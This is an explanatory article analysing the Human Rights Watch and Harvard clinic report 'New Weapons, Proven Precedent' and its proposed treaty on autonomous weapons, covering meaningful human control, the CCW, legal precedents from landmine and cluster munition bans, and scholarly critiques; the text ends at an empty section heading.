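# "New Weapons, Proven Precedent": the Human Rights Watch and Harvard Treaty Model for Autonomous Weapons

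## What the report is and what it set out to show

The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) at Harvard Law School published *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* on 20 October 2020. The 25-page report discusses what an international treaty on "killer robots" should contain. Its central claim is that governments need not invent such a treaty from scratch, because each element it needs has a precedent in existing law or in published principles for artificial intelligence. Bonnie Docherty, who led the writing, and her co-authors argue that drafters could adapt parts that states have accepted before, rather than use any single older treaty as a template, and that this should make a new treaty easier to achieve legally, politically and practically.

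### Which weapons

An autonomous weapons system selects and attacks targets based on sensor processing, without human input at that stage. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a later joint publication by Human Rights Watch and the clinic, describes the process. A user activates the system, and software processes data from cameras, radar or heat sensors until it identifies a target. The weapon then fires without a person approving or reviewing the shot.

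Armed forces have had weapons of this kind for years. The US Phalanx, a close-in gun system, detects an incoming missile and shoots it down within moments. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, an FAQ about the proposal, Docherty (2020) judged that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence seem to stay within acceptable human control. They operate under tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions and not people, and a human can override them. She thought a final treaty was unlikely to restrict their use.

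"Fully autonomous weapons" are a narrower class of systems that select and engage targets without *meaningful human control*, which means a substantive human role in the use of force, beyond switching the machine on. In 2020 Docherty and her co-authors still wrote about such weapons in the conditional. The nearest familiar example is the loitering munition, a drone that stays in the air searching for a target and then attacks it. Human Rights Watch (2025) recalled a UN finding that loitering munitions "hunted down and remotely engaged" fighters in Libya. That wording leaves open whether a person approved each strike, and in the same article the organisation wrote that humans still make the final decisions on specific attacks. Whether a loitering munition counts as fully autonomous depends on both its design and its use, so two drones of the same model could be classified differently. The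 relevant factors include how long the drone searches, over how wide an area, and what it may attack.

The proposed treaty would cover the whole class, including Phalanx, so that governments would have to assess every such system and no problematic one would be missed. Its restrictions would apply mainly to weapons that lack meaningful human control or might be used without it.

### The laws of war and the CCW

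International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. The two rules that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires warring parties to tell civilians from combatants at all times and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Fighters who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders must weigh this case by case, and the legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have decided. The Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899, covers matters that no treaty addresses and keeps civilians under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

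Governments broadly agree that this law applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about how. Docherty's case for new law starts from that disagreement, arguing that the people who negotiated the existing rules expected humans to carry them out. The rules she relies on also concern the use of weapons, whereas a treaty could also cover their development and production, as well as their use in policing, where human rights law governs the use of force.

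Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted it in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols contain the rules on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol, so a binding agreement on autonomous weapons could take that form. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties in March 2025.

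The CCW takes decisions by consensus, which is weaker than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, define consensus in practice as the absence of a formal objection from any state. A state can dislike parts of a text and record its reservations but still let the text pass. If any state formally objects, the text fails however many others support it, so critics call this a de facto veto. Ebo and Prizeman credit the practice with keeping militarily significant states in the negotiations, including sceptics of new rules on autonomous weapons, but acknowledge that it has made substantive progress difficult. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated them outside the CCW. The practice was still producing deadlock on autonomous weapons in November 2026, when Russia blocked formal negotiations, as Stanciuc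 reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

*New Weapons, Proven Precedent* uses "lethal autonomous weapons system" (LAWS) as another name for a fully autonomous weapon, but the term has a different meaning in the CCW's discussions. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has studied the subject since 2017. Its working draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), uses the term for a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. This definition does not depend on whether anyone has *meaningful* control. Phalanx would seem to fit it, which makes the CCW term closer to the report's broad class than to its fully autonomous weapons.

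### Authors and earlier versions

In 2020 Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 160 non-governmental organisations in 65 countries. Docherty worked for both publishers, as a senior researcher in the Arms Division of Human Rights Watch and as the clinic's associate director of armed conflict and civilian protection. Four clinic students, Alev Erhan, Ayako Fujihara, Daniel Moubayed and Shaiba Rather, contributed to the report's research, analysis and writing.

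The two organisations had been making the case against fully autonomous weapons since 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* lists nine of their publications up to August 2018, with Docherty as principal author, on subjects from criminal liability to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Nearly all of that work was about why states should prohibit the weapons. The first full account of what a prohibition should contain came in November 2019, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots issued *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a short paper that Docherty prepared with her students. According to the International Human Rights Clinic (2020), the team analysed government positions, legal precedent and technical publications, and consulted lawyers, ethicists and technology experts.

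Docherty then presented the proposal at a diplomatic seminar in Rio de Janeiro on 20 February 2020 and turned the talk into a chapter, *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. The chapter describes the legal problems, argues that only a binding instrument would deal with them, and closes with the treaty's elements. On 2 April she presented the Key Elements paper and its companion answers to the Berlin Forum, which Germany had moved online because of the pandemic. The October report keeps the elements, often word for word, but replaces most of the chapter's argument about gaps in existing law with the precedents.

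In the Key Elements paper, Docherty wrote that the treaty's bans "could" extend to systems that target people, whether or not a human controls them, and she kept that hedge in the Rio chapter. The February answers and the October report included such a ban in the proposal without the hedge. The Key Elements paper attributed three problems to the lack of human control: the affront to dignity, the absence of human judgment and the difficulty of holding anyone liable. It raised discrimination only in connection with weapons that target people, but the October report listed it alongside the other three.

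The people who designed the treaty elements also wrote the report defending them, on behalf of a coalition that had already adopted them. That does not make the legal parallels wrong, but the report argues for the treaty and uses precedents sought out to support it.

### Four concerns

The report covers the concerns in one paragraph. Its notes cite, for the reasoning behind them, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates.

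The dignity argument is that a machine cannot comprehend the value of a human life, so letting it decide who dies treats the victim as a set of data points. In the 2016 memorandum, Human Rights Watch and the clinic added that people feel the weight of killing, and that empathy can restrain them only if they control whom to target and when to fire. This objection concerns how the decision is made, so it would still apply to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

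A weapon that sorts people by indicators risks discriminating against some of them. A programmer could include age, gender or race in the target description, and algorithmic bias could have the same effect unintentionally. Of the report's concerns, this one fits least well with its diagnosis that most of the problems come from a lack of human control, because a biased system can also mislead a person who makes the final decision. Human Rights Watch and the clinic partly addressed this in their 2025 publication, which argued that an operator who does not understand why the system recommended a target can hardly scrutinise the recommendation or correct it in time.

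Human judgment matters in applying the rules of distinction and proportionality. Combatants often wear civilian clothes and hide among civilians, so recognising them can depend on gestures, body language or tone of voice, which people read by relating to other people. Docherty argued in the Rio chapter that proportionality takes more than a quantitative calculation, and that nobody can program a robot in advance for every situation on a battlefield. She doubted that a machine could ever replicate the necessary judgment. Better technology could prove that forecast wrong, but the report also argues that even if a system could exercise such judgment, the law's drafters designed it for humans to implement. Greater accuracy would not answer that argument, though a reader who cares only about how many civilians survive may find it unpersuasive.

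Accountability is the most strictly legal of the four. A machine cannot form criminal intent or be meaningfully punished, so courts need a person to hold responsible for an unlawful killing. A commander who deploys the weapon to commit a crime is liable in the ordinary way. It is harder to hold anyone responsible when the system does something its operator could not foresee. Convicting the operator would be difficult and arguably unfair, and a superior is liable for subordinates' actions only if he or she was able to prevent or punish them. Under the remedy in the 2016 memorandum, the law would require meaningful human control, and a commander could be criminally liable for using a weapon without it, even if the attack itself was lawful.

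### Method, recommendations and omissions

The report compares each treaty element with earlier texts that resemble it in structure, purpose or vocabulary. Most are treaties: Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the Arms Trade Treaty, the conventions that ban particular weapons, and agreements on human rights and the environment. Because autonomy raises some questions that older law does not address, the report also draws on principles for artificial intelligence. For these it relies largely on a white paper from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which compared 36 sets of principles from governments, companies and civil society.

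"Precedent" has a looser meaning in the report than in a courtroom, where an earlier ruling may bind a later judge. A state that has banned one weapon doesn't have to ban another, but the older texts give drafters models and show that governments have accepted comparable duties before. This suits the report's purpose, which the International Human Rights Clinic's press release, *Shared Concerns, Desire for Human Control Should Spur Regulation* (2020), describes as calming the worry that such new and fast-changing weapons would complicate negotiations. The release also names France, India, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States as countries that called any move towards a treaty "premature" while investing heavily in military AI. Precedents do less to persuade such governments, because they could accept every parallel and still prefer to wait.

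The report's summary ends with three recommendations. States should agree to open treaty negotiations before the end of 2021 and try to conclude them quickly; build on the precedents in earlier treaties and other frameworks; and set out their national positions on the treaty's structure and content. The deadline coincided with the CCW's next five-yearly review conference, in December 2021. States had agreed in 2019 to prepare for the conference by considering a "normative and operational framework". In the Rio chapter, Docherty criticised this phrase as intentionally vague because it could mean a binding protocol or a list of voluntary good practices. The recommendations don't tie the treaty to the CCW, and the clinic noted in its press release that states could negotiate it elsewhere.

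"New Weapons, Proven Precedent" contains no draft articles and leaves the exact language to negotiators. It mentions reporting duties, verification, compliance mechanisms and regular meetings of the parties, and notes that existing treaties offer plenty of models, but it treats the details as beyond its scope. The lack of detail matters most for verification. An inspector can count landmines in a depot but can learn much less from looking at a loitering munition on a shelf, because the difference between a lawful weapon and a prohibited one may lie in its software, or in what its operator knows and has time to do.

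## The proposed treaty: three obligations and meaningful human control

The proposal combines a general duty, two bans, and rules for using all sensor-driven weapons that are not banned. The general duty, the rules on use and one of the bans all use meaningful human control as their standard. The other ban, on weapons that select people as targets, is based mainly on human dignity.

### The three obligations

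The general obligation would require states to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". It regulates conduct rather than specific technologies, so drafters would not need to foresee every future weapon. "Use of force" is a term in human rights law as well as in the laws of war, so the obligation would also cover policing. In October 2020 Human Rights Watch and the clinic gave a reason for regulating conduct that was not in the Key Elements paper: decisions about targets now pass through many people and programs, and an obligation based on conduct can cover the algorithms at every stage, not only the one that fires. The general obligation would also close loopholes in the treaty's other rules and guide how governments interpret them.

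The prohibitions would outlaw the development, production and use of weapons that are unacceptable by their nature, however carefully a soldier uses them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said in its February 2020 answers that states would have to stop research on technology that could serve only fully autonomous weapons or that is explicitly intended for them. Research on civilian or unarmed military autonomy could continue, but nobody could use the results in a weapon that lacked meaningful human control.

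One ban covers systems that "by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control", such as complex systems whose machine-learning algorithms produce effects that people cannot predict or explain.

The other ban covers systems that use target profiles to select people. *'Target profiles' as a basis for rules relating to autonomy* (Moyes, 2019) defined a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Every weapon in the treaty's scope has one, including Phalanx, whose profile describes an incoming missile. The ban applies only to systems whose profiles represent people through data such as weight, heat or sound.

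The positive obligations apply to all other systems that select and engage targets. States could own these weapons but use them only with meaningful human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' Key Elements paper gives examples: the treaty could require operators to understand a system before activating it, set minimum standards of predictability and reliability, and limit how long or where a system operates. The October report omits these examples and refers negotiators to the components of control.

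### How the ban on targeting people changed

The Key Elements paper included the ban on targeting people only as an option, but it became a full part of the proposal in February 2020. Both texts would ban systems that target people "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control".

The October report counts it as one of two categories of prohibition, but words it more loosely. It drops the "regardless" clause and describes the category as systems that engage humans "in morally or legally unacceptable ways". A government could read that phrase as allowing systems that engage humans in acceptable ways. The rest of the report points against this reading. The summary lists systems that use such data to select human targets among the banned weapons, without any exception, and the section on dignity treats killing on the basis of such data as wrong in itself.

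The report's chapter on meaningful human control inconsistently describes the prohibitions as bans on systems that "inherently lack" such control. That description fits only the control-based ban, since a weapon that targets people could be under close human control and still be illegal. The treaty would therefore rest on two principles, and a government could accept one without the other.

### The components of control

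The proposal divides meaningful human control into components of three types.

| Type | Components | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | The operator understands the operational environment, understands how the system works and what it might identify as a target, and has sufficient time to deliberate | To judge whether an attack is lawful and ethical |
| Technological | The system is predictable and reliable and relays relevant information to the operator; a human can intervene after activation | To trust the system to act as directed, and to redirect or abort an attack if civilians arrive or fighters surrender |
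| Operational | Limits on the time between a human's legal assessment and the use of force, on how long the system operates, on the nature and size of the area, and on the types of target (such as personnel or materiel) | To keep the information behind the decision from going out of date |

A system is predictable if it behaves as people expect and reliable if it performs consistently. A weapon that always mistakes tractors for tanks is reliable but not predictable to an operator who does not know about the flaw.

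No component is sufficient alone. An abort button is of little use to an operator who has two seconds to press it and no information about the target area. The texts also do not establish which components are necessary. They set no minimum time for deliberation, no maximum area and no acceptable error rate, and the Key Elements paper left to "further analysis" which components should become legal prerequisites. Two governments could therefore accept the whole list and still disagree about whether a particular weapon is under meaningful human control.

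### Five cases

A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, such as Phalanx, is within the treaty's scope, but neither ban seems to fit it, because it targets munitions and the Campaign thought it probably stayed under meaningful human control. The positive obligations would govern its use. But a crew can hardly deliberate about a missile that will arrive in seconds. Perhaps the relevant deliberation happens earlier, when an officer switches the gun on, or perhaps strict operational limits can make up for the lack of it. The proposal does not settle this, and the answer affects other weapons too. Sari (2026) groups Phalanx with the Israeli Harpy and Harop loitering munitions as systems that work without operator input during an engagement, so the technology alone doesn't separate a defensive gun from a weapon that searches for targets.

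Suppose instead that a sentry gun on a border fires at human heat signatures, and an operator watching a screen can abort. Under the February 2020 wording, the ban on targeting people applies despite the operator's presence. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) includes "heat-shape" in its list of indicators. The 2019 text might have allowed the gun if negotiators had declined the optional ban and judged the abort button sufficient. The gun also raises a problem under existing law. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, points out that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected, and that body heat does not reveal whether someone is wounded or surrendering.

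The sentry gun is harder to classify if it waits for the operator to approve each shot. The operator then selects the target, which probably puts the gun outside the treaty's scope, even if the operator approves every request without looking.

A loitering munition that seeks tanks in a set area for two hours does not fall under the ban on targeting people, although the crews may die. The Campaign's 2021 definition covers target profiles "intended to represent people", and this munition's profile represents a vehicle. Unless the munition is too complex to predict, the positive obligations apply, and the mission already has limits on its duration, area and type of target. Little may change in two hours over empty desert, but near a town, refugees could enter the area or a tank crew could surrender. The operator's assessment would then be out of date unless the munition could send back images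 and accept a recall. The texts set no maximum duration or area, and they do not specify whether the munition must have a recall link, which an enemy can jam.

The Key Elements paper has the clearer rule for weapons whose learned parameters change in the field. Its examples of banned systems include those that "allow critical system parameters to change without human authorization". The October report drops this example, and its test is whether machine learning would make the weapon's effects unpredictable or inexplicable. A drone that adjusted its own target recognition overnight would fail the Key Elements test, but under the October report its maker could argue that testing had shown the results to be predictable. Neither text defines "critical" or specifies how much unpredictability is too much. It is also unclear whether an officer could authorise a whole night's changes with one signature.

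Software that recommends targets for human approval is the hardest case to classify under the proposed treaty. It doesn't fire, and a person makes the final selection, so the bans and the positive obligations do not clearly apply. The general obligation might, since it was meant to cover algorithms throughout the targeting process. But the October report limits all the treaty elements to weapons systems that select and engage targets from sensor data "rather than human inputs". A government could rely on that sentence to keep recommendation software outside the treaty.

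This gap could matter most in a large air campaign. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news article, described the Pentagon's recent push to deploy AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran. Democrats in Congress feared that the administration wanted to undermine safety protocols and human input. In a hypothetical campaign, recommendation software might help a force strike 1,000 targets in a day, including a former barracks where families now live.

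That pace would mean one target every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so the figure wouldn't measure how long anyone studied each target, but a treaty that requires "sufficient time" would need some way to judge that. If nobody had updated the intelligence on the barracks, whoever approved the strike would have lacked the understanding of the environment that the decision-making components require, whether or not the software contributed to the mistake.

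Requiring a human signature would not necessarily help. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn of a trap in which policymakers try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes another option, which is to define the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal is meant to integrate such software into the armed forces, but the same definition in a treaty would make it harder to exclude software that only recommends targets.

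### Is the term too vague?

The group Article 36 did most to popularise the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits it with making the phrase central to the debate, as a proposed legal requirement for each individual attack. Crootof's *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) showed that, despite the phrase's popularity, there was little agreement on what it meant. One state might require a person's informed approval of every action a weapon takes. Another might accept a supervisor with a veto, and a third might regard the original programming as enough control, which would exclude very little.

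Listing the components of meaningful human control shifts the disagreement to what each component requires. When the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that operators have "sufficient information" and proper training, Crootof expected states to argue about what was sufficient and proper. The same objection applies to the treaty proposal's "sufficient time for deliberation".

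She also asked at which level control must occur, since the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders an attack and the soldier who carries it out each control something different. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* illustrates the problem with an imaginary drone that requests permission to strike a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The article calls it a mistake to ask only whether this operator had control. Someone had already decided to field a drone that could fire without the operator's answer. The general obligation could cover that decision, but the decision-making components describe only what "the human operator" should know and have time for.

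Crootof did not reject the term, arguing that states find it easier to agree on a vague principle first and work out the details later. The laws of war already ban weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", a rule that settles extreme cases but leaves room for good-faith disagreement about the rest. In its February 2020 answers, the Campaign similarly argued that courts already apply standards such as "effective control", whose meaning becomes clearer over time. This parallel is only partly reassuring, because the International Court of Justice gave "effective control" much of its meaning by deciding a case, and the proposal mentions compliance mechanisms without naming a body that would do the same for weapons.

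Crootof's condition was that the new standard must not undermine the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, had proposed that commanders must have full awareness of the target area and be able to suspend an attack rapidly. A strict reading of this proposal would outlaw many ordinary weapons, because nobody can recall a projectile after launch. It could also favour a piloted bomber over a precision-guided munition that would kill fewer bystanders. Crootof would reject any definition that prioritises human control even when that increases the risk to soldiers and civilians.

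The components are flexible enough to meet that condition, but the ban on targeting people may not be, because it would apply even to a system that had proved more accurate than soldiers.

Crootof also doubted that control would solve the accountability problem. An informed operator might deploy a well-tested system that then unexpectedly kills civilians. If nobody acted wilfully, nobody could be convicted under international criminal law. She proposed "war torts", a system of international liability that would compensate victims and recognise the fault of states.

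### Control or judgment

The United States uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. A week later, in a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

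The Campaign objects that "judgment" describes thinking but not action. A person who has control can both reason about an attack and make the machine follow that reasoning. "Intervention", another alternative to "control", suggests that a human can interfere with events without directing them. As an example, the Campaign cites a 1986 International Court of Justice ruling that US funding of the Nicaraguan contra rebels was unlawful intervention but did not give the US effective control over them.

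In the October report, Human Rights Watch and the clinic adopted Article 36's reasons for preferring "meaningful" to other adjectives. By this reasoning, the word is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context, and it comes from an overarching principle, whereas "effective" and "sufficient" depend on outcomes. The contrast with "appropriate" is weaker than it looks, because under the proposal's own components, the control a weapon needs would also vary with its surroundings, its targets and how long it operates.

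"Appropriate" is also vague, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to fix this in a draft defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, give operators adequate monitoring data, and record how they selected targets. Several of these requirements closely match the proposal's technological components. The two texts differ more in what they would forbid. The Senate draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the only categorical ban the article describes concerns the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

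In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Department of Defense should replace its official phrase with "meaningful human control."

### Dignity as a ground for a ban

Dignity is a difficult basis for a ban because similar objections apply to conventional weapons. An artillery shell cannot comprehend the value of a human life any more than an algorithm can, and the crew that fired it may never see whom it killed. Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist, concluded that autonomous weapons can violate human dignity in several ways but are not unique in doing so, and advised opponents of these weapons not to rely on dignity alone. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, objected that asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, so opponents need independent evidence.

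Defenders of the argument can reply that a person decided to fire the shell at that place and time, and could have decided otherwise, whereas nobody makes that decision about the particular victim once someone activates an autonomous weapon. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, described humans as both physically and psychologically absent from such a killing. Article 36's podcast episode *Target profiles and labels* makes the same point about the machine, which never recognises a person as a person. It detects a pattern that someone has programmed it to label a target, which may be no more than a weight above a few kilograms.

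The reply is strongest for policing. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) recounts that Heyns called the use of such force there an "affront to human dignity". Police officers may generally kill only because of the threat a particular person poses, whereas soldiers may attack enemy combatants because they are combatants. A machine that sorts people into categories is much further from meeting the police standard than the military one.

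In war, the line the proposal draws between people and objects weakens the reply. When a loitering munition destroys a tank, nobody decides about the particular crew inside, yet the treaty could allow the attack. Supporters can answer that a tank is easier to identify as a lawful target than a person is. That is a good reason to treat the two weapons differently, but it concerns the ability to distinguish lawful targets and doesn't support the objection based on dignity.

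Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that if the case for a ban relies on distinction, the weapons become acceptable once machines can tell civilians from combatants. They would therefore put the argument from dignity first. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that the theoretical case that these weapons are "evil in themselves" is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to demand a prohibition.

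## The argument from earlier treaties and AI principles

"New Weapons, Proven Precedent" argues that because states have accepted comparable obligations before, and for similar reasons, a new treaty should be easier to achieve legally, politically and practically. It supports this by pairing each treaty element with older texts. Some pairs share a purpose or a prohibition, but others share only a structure or a word, which is weaker evidence that governments would agree again.

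| Proposed element | Main precedents | What matches | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General obligation | Additional Protocol I, Article 48; Arms Trade Treaty, Article 1 | A broad provision guides the reading of detailed rules | Article 48 states a principle that is now customary law; Article 1 states aims |
| Ban on weapons without meaningful human control | Treaties on mines, biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers | States outlawed whole types of weapon, some of them partly because people could not control them | Each type was easier to define |
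| Ban on targeting people | Human rights treaties; dignity language in the cluster munitions treaty | Dignity and equality have legal standing | None bans a weapon for the way it selects a person |
| Positive obligations | Additional Protocol I, Article 57; Arms Trade Treaty, Articles 7 and 11 | States must take specified steps before attacking or exporting arms | Neither treaty addresses control over a machine |

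### General duties and precautions

Additional Protocol I, which supplemented the Geneva Conventions in 1977, has the structure closest to that of the proposed treaty. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and Article 57 lists precautions, such as verifying targets and warning civilians where possible. The proposed treaty also begins with a general duty, followed by bans and then required steps.

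The rule of distinction in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I is also customary law, so it binds every warring party, whether or not it has joined the protocol. No customary rule yet requires meaningful human control. Article 48 is therefore a precedent for where to put a general obligation in a treaty, but not evidence that states accept this requirement.

The other precedents for a general obligation are weaker. Human Rights Watch and the clinic concede that Article 1 of the Arms Trade Treaty does not, strictly speaking, create an obligation. They also note that the articles headed "General Obligations" in several weapons bans list specific prohibitions and duties.

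The Arms Trade Treaty is a more useful model for positive obligations. Under Article 7, an exporting state must assess whether the arms might contribute to violations of the laws of war or human rights, and must refuse the sale if an "overriding risk" remains after mitigation. Article 11 requires measures against diversion. Drafters could adapt the Article 7 assessment into a check before each deployment of an autonomous weapon. The check would have the same weakness as the original assessment, in which the exporting government judges its own sale.

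The October report cites Protocol I as an example of law responding to technology, because the earlier Hague Regulations of 1907 predated aerial bombing. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, used aircraft as an example of failed regulation. An early ban on aerial bombardment did not outlast the invention of the aeroplane, and she cites a suggestion that governments let it lapse to explore the military uses of flight. Protocol I's protections for civilians came 70 years after the Hague Regulations and after two world wars.

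### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause appeals to humanity and public conscience where no treaty applies. It first appeared in the preamble to a Hague convention on land warfare, and Protocol I contains a version of it. Human Rights Watch and the clinic interpret it as a requirement to consider ethical standards. They cite similar language in earlier weapons bans as evidence that states outlawed those weapons partly on moral grounds.

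The treaties use this language for different purposes. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) restates the clause in its original role, as protection in cases the convention does not cover. The Mine Ban Treaty (1997), which outlaws anti-personnel mines, treats the campaign for a total ban as evidence of public conscience. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons calls any use of them "abhorrent to the principles of humanity".

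All three passages are in preambles, and the bans come in later articles that name the weapon. Campaigners can use the clause as a recognised way to raise moral objections in a legal negotiation, as opponents of blinding lasers did in the 1990s. But it contains no test of what the public conscience condemns, so a government that disagrees about autonomous weapons can deny that the clause applies to those weapons.

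### Landmines and cluster munitions

Landmines are the report's best example of a ban based on a lack of human control. The Mine Ban Treaty covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ICRC contrasts them with most other weapons, which someone must aim and fire. Mines that a soldier detonates by remote control remain legal. Canada explained the difference to the Landmine Monitor by describing a soldier who "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision as to detonation".

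The same explosive device can therefore be illegal with a tripwire and legal with a remote trigger. This supports the case for a new treaty, because a banned drone might also differ from a lawful one only in what triggers it to fire.

Crootof, however, classifies a simple landmine as "automated" rather than autonomous, because it responds predictably to a preset trigger and does not select a target. Its user knows what will set it off but not who will, while the user of a system that learns may not know the trigger either. Mines thus illustrate the danger of separating a human decision from its victim, but they are a poor guide to regulating unpredictable software.

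Anti-vehicle mines are a harder case for the report. The treaty's definition of a "mine" includes devices that a vehicle sets off, but its ban covers only anti-personnel mines. No soldier decides when an anti-vehicle mine explodes, and a civilian bus can set one off. If lack of human control were enough to justify a ban, states should have banned both types.

The treaty distinguishes between mines aimed at people and mines aimed at vehicles. That makes it a better model for the proposed ban on systems that target people than for the control-based ban, which the report cites it to support. The distinction also fits the proposal's more lenient treatment of munitions that hunt tanks. But the treaty's reasons differ from the proposal's. Its preamble describes mines that kill or maim hundreds of people every week and obstruct reconstruction, and does not object to how a mine selects its victim.

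Article 2(2)(c) of the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* presents a different difficulty. It exempts a munition that meets all of five conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object";
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

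An artillery shell could therefore legally release two heavy submunitions that scan the ground and attack the vehicles they detect. The exemption's stated purpose is to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions. States banning a weapon because it harmed civilians thus accepted sensor-based targeting as part of the solution.

Supporters of the proposal can answer that such a submunition searches briefly, over ground that a gunner has chosen, so a human still has meaningful control. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the exemption a precedent for regulating sensor-guided weapons, as the positive obligations would, and gives no support to a ban.

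Even the history of landmines offers two models. In 1996, parties to the CCW amended its mines protocol to restrict anti-personnel mines without banning them. A year later, a group of states agreed to a total ban in a separate treaty. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws on the 1996 protocol to argue for regulation.

"New Weapons, Proven Precedent" also cites existing treaties as models for monitoring compliance. Under Article 8 of the Mine Ban Treaty, a party can ask another to explain its conduct within 28 days, and a majority of parties can send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. The inspected state may make arrangements to protect "sensitive equipment, information and areas". This exception need not hide much in a landmine inspection, but a government that had to prove its drones were under human control could use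 it to withhold the targeting software.

### What "control" means in other areas of law

Concern about control also contributed to the bans on biological and chemical weapons. A 1969 report by the UN secretary-general warned that wind could disperse the agents, so controlling them depended on predicting the weather. The General Assembly then voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, to declare the use of such weapons contrary to international law, calling their effects "often uncontrollable and unpredictable".

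That concern was about what happens after a weapon is released, since a gas cloud can drift from soldiers to a village. The precedent fits the proposal's example of machine-learning systems with unpredictable effects. It fits less well with a dependable autonomous weapon that attacks exactly the targets it was built to attack, because the objection to that weapon is that a machine chooses what to attack.

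To show that "control" is familiar legal language, Human Rights Watch and the clinic cite several other bodies of law. Commanders can be criminally liable for the acts of subordinates under their "effective command and control". Courts have used "effective control" and "overall control" to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. In both areas, control is a condition for responsibility. A commander who lacked control may escape liability, and the rule does not in itself require anyone to acquire it, whereas the proposed treaty would make control a duty.

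Environmental law does impose a duty of control. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to "prevent, reduce and control" marine pollution, and other treaties govern hazardous waste. This duty is the nearest match in form, but a state can control pollution through permits and inspections, without an official deciding on each discharge. A government could argue by analogy that testing and licensing an autonomous weapon gives it enough control. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty would reject that argument because they want a person to understand the particular situation in which force is used.

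The precedents for dignity have a similar gap, since none of them prohibits a weapon on the grounds that a machine selects the person it kills. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights recognise the inherent dignity of every person. The cluster munitions treaty also recognises dignity, but in connection with victims' rights and the help they should receive. "New Weapons, Proven Precedent" acknowledges that this concerns remedies after an attack, but argues that it still strengthens the case for considering dignity beforehand.

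### Civilian AI principles

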